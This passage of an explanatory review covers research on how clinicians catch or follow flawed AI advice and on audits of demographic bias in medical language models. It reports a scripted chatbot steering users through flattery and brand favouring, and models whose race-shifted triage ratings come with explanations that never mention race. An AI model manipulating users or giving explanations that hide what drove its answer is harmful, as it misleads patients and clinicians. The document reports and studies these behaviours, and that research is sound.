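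The woman with drooping eyelids had symptoms that contradicted the advice, but a wrong coefficient may show up only in the results of many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice this kind of evidence as it accumulates.

In two experiments published in July 2026, a total of 223 doctors treated patients with a made-up disease. Each doctor saw 60 patients. The only information about each patient was a label, supposedly from an AI system. It marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

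| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Share of "low" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

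In the first experiment, believing the label produced evidence that seemed to support it. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, but only about 48% of the "low" patients would, because fewer "low" patients got the drug. A doctor who compares those totals will conclude that the label was right. To see that it was wrong, the doctor has to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recover at the same rate of 70%. A low score on the birth calculator could become self-fulfilling in the same way.

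The doctors' trust in the label was more reasonable than it looks. On average, a doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients. With so few patients, the random error in the difference between the two recovery rates is about 14 percentage points, so a doctor couldn't have ruled out a real difference of 20 points. The doctors also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI system, and many probably assumed someone had. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been appropriate.

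The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. Patients were just as likely to recover without the drug, yet the doctors rated it moderately effective even for "low" patients. Doctors who gave more doses tended to rate it higher. They may have remembered the recoveries that followed treatment and given too little weight to those that happened without it.

The label described drug sensitivity and had no stated connection with sex, race or age, so the experiments don't show whether doctors would trust a demographic label as much. No single case contained the facts needed to catch the error. The 60 cases together provided much better evidence, especially about the useless drug, and combining all the doctors' records would have settled both questions. A hospital that relies on doctors' memories instead of a spreadsheet to track outcomes by group will probably miss errors of this kind.

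### The same advice for different patients

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) varied the patient and kept the advice the same. Fifty US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man play the patient, and half saw a Black woman read the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. They then saw a prepared answer from GPT-4 for two of the questions, and could question the model themselves for the other two. They could change their answers each time.

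Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The researchers conclude that the advice improved decisions without adding bias. The averages support this, but with only 25 doctors in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how they used the advice. A gap of about 15 points between the two patients remained. It ran in the opposite direction from the bias an earlier study found with the same videos, perhaps because a researcher was watching the doctors this time. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

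Goh's team didn't plant any errors, demographic or otherwise. The case contained what the doctors needed to answer the questions, although some seem to have missed a subtle change on the heart tracing. The experiment tests whether doctors use mostly good advice equally for two different patients, so it can't show whether they would notice advice that was wrong because the patient was a Black woman.

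The experiment does show how readily doctors change their minds. The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the doctors initially gave that answer, and most of the improvement came from questions like this one. But the benefit depended on the version of the model. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead. That advice would have confirmed the wrong answer that 62% of the doctors had initially given.

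### Bad recommendations that doctors did stop

The best results for human review come from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin played the patient and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors could examine the mannequin, read the chart and watch the monitor. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses they believed an AI system had recommended. Finally, they said whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

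Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if we count requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

For the override condition, these figures give *s* = 83% and *f* = 29%. If stopping a safe recommendation does as much harm as stopping an unsafe one does good, review helps only when more than about 26% of recommendations are unsafe, which would be an appalling error rate for a real system. But the two outcomes are very unlikely to matter equally here, because an extreme dose could kill the patient, while a doctor who stops a safe recommendation usually gives another reasonable dose. If a correct stop does ten times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold falls to about 3.4%.

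These doctors did much better than those in the other experiments. They had already committed themselves to a dose, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Either could have made them more sceptical. But the errors were also much more conspicuous, which probably explains more of the difference. One recommendation was to give a patient whose blood pressure was already high much more of a drug that raises it.

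Eye-tracking data, which the team could collect for only 19 of the doctors, fit this explanation. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew.

Wrong assumptions about a group seldom produce such obvious errors. An eGFR of 14.8 is an ordinary result for someone with failing kidneys, and a clinician can't tell from the number alone that it's too low for a muscular woman. None of the unsafe doses in Festor's experiment came from a demographic assumption, so the 83% is probably too high for errors of that kind.

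### What a written case leaves out

In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which findings to list. The clinician only has to weigh the findings, and the research on formulas suggests that people are worse at combining facts than at collecting them. A written case doesn't test whether a doctor would have noticed a patient's build or asked about her training, so it could make care teams look less useful than they are.

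Clinicians in these studies also couldn't order a test and act on the result. Qazi's team gave points for sensible next steps, but the doctors never learned what those steps would have shown. A vignette measures the reviewer's first suspicion but leaves out the confirmatory test, which turned net harm into net benefit in the earlier example of a reviewer with a 5% rate of mistaken overrides.

Other features of the experiments may make clinicians look better at noticing errors than they are in practice. The advice was wrong in half the AI cases for Qazi's treatment group and a third of those for Festor's doctors, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. In a hospital where a model is wrong about one patient in several hundred, clinicians will probably check it less carefully. A doctor on a busy ward may also have less time to think than someone filling in a survey, though Jabbour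 and colleagues point out that real patients create more pressure to get the decision right.

None of the experiments above combined a false assumption about sex or race with a patient who could correct it in conversation, which is the situation Albert and Delano had in mind. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to that setting because doctors received spoken AI support while gathering information from a simulated patient, but the researchers still saw a sign of overreliance.

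*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations in real clinics with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could hardly tell the notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt what the chatbot had written. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, and comparing notes can't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

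## Experiments on display and workflow: what makes a check work

A hospital can change how it presents a model's advice more easily than it can make its staff more sceptical. The same prediction can appear as an instruction or a warning, before or after the clinician has decided, and with or without reasons. Researchers have tested several of these choices, although few of their trials used demographic errors and some involved no clinicians.

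### Instructions and flags

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians advice that was biased by race and religion. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight written summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

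One group got no advice. The others got advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version that suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create this bias. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence, or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

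The table shows how the man's race or religion multiplied the odds that participants called the police:

| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

A value of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a value of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men. Only the values for biased instructions are clearly different from 1.

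The wording strongly affected whether clinicians followed the biased model. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags reduced racial bias is weaker, because the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. The difference for religion is less likely to be due to chance.

This doesn't show that the clinicians spotted the bias, because each participant saw each call with only one identity and so couldn't compare the advice for a white man and a Black man in the same situation. The participants seem to have made fair decisions on their own, and the flags left them free to do so. A flag would not help if the clinician shared the model's assumption. Adam and colleagues also warn that stating race and religion openly may not trigger biases that a name, voice or photograph would.

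Good advice may also have less effect when it is given as a flag. Among clinicians who saw the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57.

A direct recommendation worked better than looser advice in a later trial with 228 US critical-care doctors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave each doctor four to six complicated cases, with advice from a model that did badly on them. A panel of five specialists had already rated every treatment. Doctors chose one of the best treatments at these rates:

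- 47.1% without advice
- 56.3% with a single recommended treatment
- 47.9% with two or three options to consider
- 42.9% with one to three options to avoid

Giving doctors a single recommendation was clearly better than listing options to avoid, but none of the three formats differed significantly from giving no advice. Doctors who always followed the single recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time.

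When the recommendation was poor, many doctors moved towards it without fully accepting it, and often ended up with a better treatment. They could do this because they had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, which varied in the amount of fluid and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. Adam's participants had only two choices, so they had to accept or reject the advice. This may be why direct advice did harm in Adam's trial but not in Sivaraman's. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test demographic errors, and a wrong "M" or "F" can't be partly corrected.

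### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could also ask clinicians to record their own judgement before the model's advice appears. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of explanations in an experiment with 199 non-clinicians. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, especially among people who like mental effort.

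However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same designs also made people rely less on correct advice. Similarly, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who had to make a provisional decision first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. These radiologists also found its advice less useful, although deciding first took no extra time.

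Deciding first therefore seems to make reviewers reject more good advice as well as more wrong advice. By the override condition, this helps patients only if wrong advice is common or does much more harm than a needless override.

Two trials with clinicians provide little evidence about catching errors. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they consulted an AI first, 82% when they consulted it second, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and these overall scores don't show how often clinicians caught wrong advice. In the chest-pain study by Goh and colleagues, doctors answered before they saw GPT-4's advice and still changed many of their answers, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

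Vejandla and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, on biased AI advice in mental-health emergencies. Cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias in people's decisions (cited in *AI Watchdog*, 2026, a study of warnings).

### Same accuracy, different errors

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them, or simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Suppose people have to say whether something is present. *H* is the share of real cases in which they say yes, *F* is the share of other cases in which they wrongly say yes, and *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve:

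$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

The *sensitivity*, *d′*, is higher for someone who is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. The *criterion*, *c*, is higher for someone who wants more evidence before saying yes.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an online experiment with 290 lay people in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a theme was present. Some groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Another group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its ambiguities. Miller had argued for this kind of support in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), on the grounds that even cognitive forcing explains only the machine's own choice.

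Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI when they saw only the recommendation, and 0.34 lower when they also saw explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people without AI, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

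Suppose a doctor detects 80% of pneumonias and wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 20% of other patients. If the doctor's criterion were 0.34 lower but their ability to tell pneumonia from other conditions were the same, they would detect 88% of pneumonias but wrongly diagnose 31% of other patients. If half of the patients had pneumonia, accuracy would hardly change (80% before and 79% after), so a trial that reported only accuracy would not show that many more patients were getting antibiotics they didn't need.

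The experiment is also a reason for caution about showing clinicians a model's uncertainty, although it didn't test clinicians or demographic errors and can't separate the effect of the uncertainty signs from that of the explanations. A more basic weakness of uncertainty displays is that a model usually calculates its confidence from the same inputs as its prediction, so a model with no information about muscle can't be less confident about a particular woman because she lifts weights.

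### Warnings

*AI Watchdog* tested warnings about manipulation on 150 lay people in the US. They planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. Without warnings, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. When a second program marked manipulative messages as they appeared, this fell to 53.7%. Asking people to write a reply to each warning gave no detectable extra benefit, and a briefing beforehand didn't clearly reduce compliance. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed modest effects.

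The people who resisted more didn't report being more aware of manipulation. A doctor might likewise reject a recommendation after a warning without knowing which assumption was wrong or which test to order.

For a warning to be useful, software must also detect when to show it. In the study, the program's labels for which messages were manipulative matched the researchers' script about 80% of the time. Before displaying an eGFR, software could search a patient's notes for testosterone treatment or heavy weight training, but it would miss anything that nobody had written down.

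Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define the *habituation effect* as the difference in outcomes between having had the tool for every decision so far and getting it for the first time now. To measure it, they propose giving and withdrawing the tool at different times for different people. Adam's participants each judged only eight calls, so that trial can't show whether clinicians would still disregard biased flags, or notice useful ones, after several hundred calls.

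### Showing what the advice is based on

Some laws require developers to show the basis of a tool's advice, but this information doesn't always help people catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, and only 35% of the time if it had one.

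Citations also made correct advice more persuasive. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves, since wrong answers with citations may have been more plausible than those without. The physicians' subgroup results cover question type and disease, not demographic errors.

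A display could instead list the variables that moved the result. The heatmaps in the earlier pneumonia experiment marked bones and left clinicians to work out that the model was relying on age, whereas a list would name age outright. An experiment about parole, not medicine, tested a display closer to this. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed 48 lay people a chart of how biased a model was and how much each variable contributed. They propose calculating the contributions as follows:

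1. Measure the gap between two ethnic groups, for example in how often the model is right when it predicts that someone will reoffend.
2. Shuffle one variable, such as age, at random among the people in the data.
3. Measure the gap again, and repeat the shuffle many times. The average fall in the gap is that variable's contribution.

In the experiment itself, however, the charts showed random numbers. The AI's advice treated ethnic groups equally and was right only half the time. The researchers measured how far each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates, and found a smaller gap when participants saw the charts:

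| | Decisions per person | Average gap, in points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI advice with chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But people made more decisions when they had charts, and a gap based on few decisions tends to be large by chance alone. The last column shows the average gap for people who ignore ethnicity and are right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy. The observed gaps are no larger than this, so the charts may have had no effect on them. The researchers concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions didn't matter, but this calculation suggests that they did. The experiment also couldn't show whether people catch a biased model, because the advice wasn't biased.

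This kind of chart shows how a model behaves across many people. For one patient, software could print the kidney estimates for "M" and "F" side by side, so that nobody has to think of running the equation twice. None of these trials tested a display like this.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Some systems hide a prediction when the model is unsure, and leave the decision to a clinician. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. For a yes-or-no question, a common version works like this:

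1. The model estimates the probability *p* that its preferred answer is right.
2. It converts *p* into a confidence score, ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The score is 0 when *p* is 50% and rises as *p* approaches 100%.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the developers have chosen.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the clinician sees the prediction. Otherwise, the clinician decides without it.

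Hiding uncertain predictions usually makes the remaining ones more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups. On one of their five datasets, made up of sentence pairs, hiding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On another, the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, and the groups were combinations of hair colour and gender. Accuracy in the worst-served group fell as more predictions were hidden.

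Chest X-rays show how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then miss the fluid in a patient who has no tube, and do so with high confidence. These patients matter most because doctors may not have found or treated the fluid yet. Hiding uncertain predictions does little for these patients because the wrong predictions aren't marked as uncertain.

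In this made-up example, a model is unsure about 200 patients in a large group and 20 in a small one:

| | Accuracy on all patients | Patients with a visible prediction | Accuracy on those patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (900) | 90% | 700 | 96% |
| Small group (100) | 60% | 80 | 56% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 87% | 780 | 92% |

The average improves while the small group does worse, so a hospital that looked only at the average would think the system had become safer for everyone.

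Jones and colleagues largely solved this problem by training models to be about equally accurate in every group before hiding any predictions. This training requires records of each person's group, and a hospital may not have them for transgender patients or people with unusual muscle mass. The experiments involved no human reviewers. The hair-colour groups were partly demographic, but the X-ray groups were based on whether a patient had fluid and whether they had a tube or other device.

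Clinicians may also misread a missing prediction. In the 2025 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. The software displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Even so, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without a model. Needless treatment stayed at about 40%.

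Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession. The trial didn't test demographic errors separately.

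### Recording why clinicians override

When a care team overrides a model, the reason could help to improve care for later patients, but only if somebody records it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a system for learning from overrides. They work at a company, Altitude, and have not yet published a test of the system's predictions. Each record would contain the patient's data, the recommendation, what the clinician did, who the clinician was, how the organisation gets paid and what happened to the patient later. The proposal sorts overrides into five types:

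- *Context*: the clinician knows something the model doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.
- *Judgement*: the clinician has the same facts but disagrees.
- *Workflow*: the clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or equipment.
- *Protocol*: a local rule requires something else.
- *Capability*: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

These distinctions matter if a model learns from overrides. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians reject a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to start a patient on it. A model that learned only from the number of rejections would stop recommending a good treatment.

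A doctor who distrusts an eGFR because the patient lifts weights would be making a context override. Under the proposal, clinicians wouldn't state their reasons, and software would infer them from patterns of overrides. Asking the team which premise it doubted and storing the result of any confirmatory test would probably be more reliable. A hospital could then compare estimates with measured filtration across many patients. It would also have to test some patients whose estimates nobody had doubted. Teams are more likely to question estimates with large errors, so testing only the doubted ones would make the equation look worse than it is.

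Even a complete record of overrides would miss corrections that clinicians make before the model runs. The clinicians who entered every patient as white in the birth calculator would appear to have accepted its score.

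## Audits of language models whose assumptions are not displayed

Anyone can see that the 2009 kidney equation has a race coefficient of 1.159, which raises every Black patient's result by 16%. A language model converts the words of a case into long lists of numbers and combines them using billions of weights set in training. No single number gives the effect of the word "Black", because that effect depends on the words around it. The word might lead the model to rate a fever as more urgent but not change its rating of a broken wrist. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same case can get different answers.

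Because these models do not display their assumptions, researchers measure a descriptor's effect by sending a model the same case twice, changing only that descriptor, and comparing the answers. This is like running the kidney equation once with M and once with F, except that a language model can give different answers to the same input.

### Which answers change

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an audit of nine language models by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in April 2025. The researchers presented each of 1,000 emergency cases (half real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget) with 32 patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They suggested CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for patients described as low-income.

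The most widely quoted result is about mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended these assessments six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the same figure but compares these patients with other groups. If the first version is correct, most of the recommendations were unnecessary, but the second doesn't establish whether they were.

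In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool that draws on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels. But it recommended mental-health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about patients labelled as unhoused, compared with 9% when the case had no label.

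Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect for dizziness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, the 12 models they tested were 7.7 percentage points less likely to recommend a mental-health referral for a homeless patient than for one with no sociodemographic label. A doctor who had read only about OpenEvidence and discounted such referrals for homeless patients would make this under-referral worse.

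### Teams of models and real emergency cases

Some newer systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before giving one answer. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion removes the effect of race. They combined five models with four communication patterns to make 20 teams, each with five copies of one model. The copies first rated a patient's urgency separately, then read some or all of the others' ratings over two rounds. A final step set a single rating from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

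The researchers used 120 real emergency cases and changed only one word, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". They ran every team three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average final rating was more urgent for the Black version, and in the other three there was no difference. The table adds up the pairs in which the two final ratings differed, out of about 1,440 pairs per model:

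| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 97 | 25 |
| Mistral | 107 | 47 |
| MedGemma | 92 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama | 70 | 0 |
| All five | 438 | 121 |

The ratings differed in about 8% of pairs. Random variation alone would shift them in each direction about equally often, so a split of 438 to 121 is strong evidence that the word affected the ratings. However, the 60 runs all used the same 120 cases from one source, so they aren't independent confirmations.

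The average effect was small, about 0.04 of a level, which is equivalent to one Black patient in 23 moving up a full level. For the 60 cases with a reference rating, the teams' ratings differed from it by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. A hospital that wanted safer triage from these models would probably gain more by reducing their general error than by removing this effect.

One case was a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 gave the White version a rating of 3. For the Black version, three copies chose 2 and two chose 3, but after one round of discussion all five chose 2. A clinician reading either record would see a unanimous and reasonable answer.

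Wang and colleagues reran two of the teams with written explanations, and the final ratings differed in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations the models wrote for those 62 pairs mentioned race, so asking for reasons would not have revealed the assumption. Telling the final step to ignore race had little effect, as did removing race from the case it received, because the earlier ratings already differed. Telling every copy of the model to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

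### How many answers would have changed anyway

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) report a much higher rate of changed answers in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, first as written and then with each of six openings that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of the 5,400 answers to questions with an added opening, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer to the original question.

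Part of this comes from how the researchers edited the questions. Their software often put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of a question without removing the original patient's description. One question then described a 45-year-old white man presenting with "a 25-year-old woman" who had double vision. MedGemma answered that version differently, but the edit had changed much more than race. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their method a stress test.

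Even an edit that changes only the intended detail can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to 919 exam cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like clear evidence of gender bias.

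A model's answer can change even when the text stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each through one model. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate varied by type of decision, from 2.2% for transfer to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

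They also show how this randomness combines with a real effect. For a yes-or-no decision, let $p_0$ be the chance of a "yes" with the first descriptor and $p_1$ the chance with the second. Two runs with the same descriptor disagree with probability $f = 2p(1-p)$. The chance that one run of each version disagrees is:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

Suppose a model recommends admission in 20% of runs when a case says "man" and in 40% when it says "woman". The word doubles the chance of admission, but the rates of disagreement hardly show it:

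| Two runs compared | Chance that the answers differ |
|---|---|
| "Man" both times | 32% |
| "Woman" both times | 48% |
| "Man" once, "woman" once | 44% |

Counting how many answers changed in each direction works much better than counting only the total, which could easily lead a researcher to conclude that the word had no effect. When the answers differ, the "woman" version is the one that recommends admission about 73% of the time. The lopsided counts in *Disparity Laundering* are therefore more convincing than the 20.3% in *Beyond Accuracy*, even though they reflect a smaller effect.

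### When the answer should change

A changed answer can be medically correct. In the earlier diabetes example, a model that left out race underestimated an Asian patient's risk and so ruled out a worthwhile screening test. A language model that recommends a blood test only when this case says "Asian" may be right. Changing "man" to "transgender man" in Sam's notes should raise the possibility of pregnancy, and a model that gave the same answer to both versions could repeat the nurse's mistake.

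Auditors can exclude the cases where a patient's sex is most obviously relevant. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, doesn't swap gender in cases about pregnancy or about testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints. But sex can also be relevant to heart disease or a creatinine result, so excluding the obvious cases doesn't settle which of the remaining differences are justified. Yang and colleagues say their method measures how sensitive a model is to a descriptor, but can't determine whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

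The swap shows that the answers differ, but deciding which is better requires results from real patients. In *Disparity Laundering*, the teams underestimated urgency relative to the reference more often than they overestimated it. The higher urgency for the Black version may therefore have been closer to correct in many cases, and the white man who was left waiting may have been the patient at risk.

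### What an unchanged answer can hide

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that race played no part either. The two answers may match by chance, as they do 56% of the time in the admission example. A model may also infer race from the rest of the record, which stays the same when one word is swapped. By 2022, researchers had shown that image models could identify patients' race from medical scans, including X-rays. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite similar work on clinical notes from which explicit mentions of race had been removed.

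A model can also be wrong about a group without using the group's name. The 2021 kidney equation would pass any test that changes only the patient's race, because race is not an input, yet it tends to underestimate filtration in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Auditors can find that error only by comparing the equation's estimates with measured filtration in many patients.

### Could a care team swap a word for its own patient?

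A clinician could copy a patient's case into a language model, change "woman" to "man", and ask again. One run of each version is enough with the kidney equation, but usually not with a language model. Wang and colleagues describe a patient whom a model team rated 4 in the White version and 3 in the Black version in two runs. In another run, the team rated both versions 3, so a clinician who tried the swap once could have found a difference or none.

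In the admission example, a clinician would need about 80 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Software could do these runs automatically. It could also turn off most of the randomness, a change that made three of the four models that Bellibatlu's team ran on local machines fully consistent. Even then, the clinician would need to compare the result with some rewordings that keep the same meaning, because a consistent model can still react to phrasing. A real record is also harder to edit than an invented case. Changing one "F" to "M" in notes that also mention a hysterectomy makes the record contradict itself, as in the case of the man who presented with a 25-year-old woman.

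If the answer does change, the most useful response is probably to look for the fact that the model was guessing at. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested ten models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, on 1,152 invented cases. Half described textbook anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever the patient's race or sex. The other half were ambiguous. In those, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients with the same symptoms. (The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to get this diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The rate was about 2.5 times as high.)

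The ambiguous cases have no true diagnosis, so the study can't show which answers were wrong. It suggests that a demographic word affects the model's answer most when the clinical facts leave the diagnosis unclear. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern with dizziness, where clearer diagnostic detail reduced the differences. A care team that gets anorexia for one version of a case and depression for the other would learn more about the diagnosis by asking the patient about food and body weight than by running the model another 80 times.

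Software could also run every version and average the answers. Wang and colleagues found that either averaging or deleting race from the case given to every copy of the model removed the racial gap in triage without making the ratings less accurate. Both methods assume that race should make no difference, which is reasonable for a fever but could harm the patient who needs a diabetes test.

### Telling the model about an exception

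A care team can also tell a language model that an assumption doesn't fit a patient, for example by mentioning that a woman with a high creatinine level lifts weights. But the model may accept whatever the clinician says, including a mistake.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at various settings, 21 versions in all, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version first worked on a case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. Expert lists included the correct diagnosis, while misleading lists left it out and suggested steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, some of them harmful.

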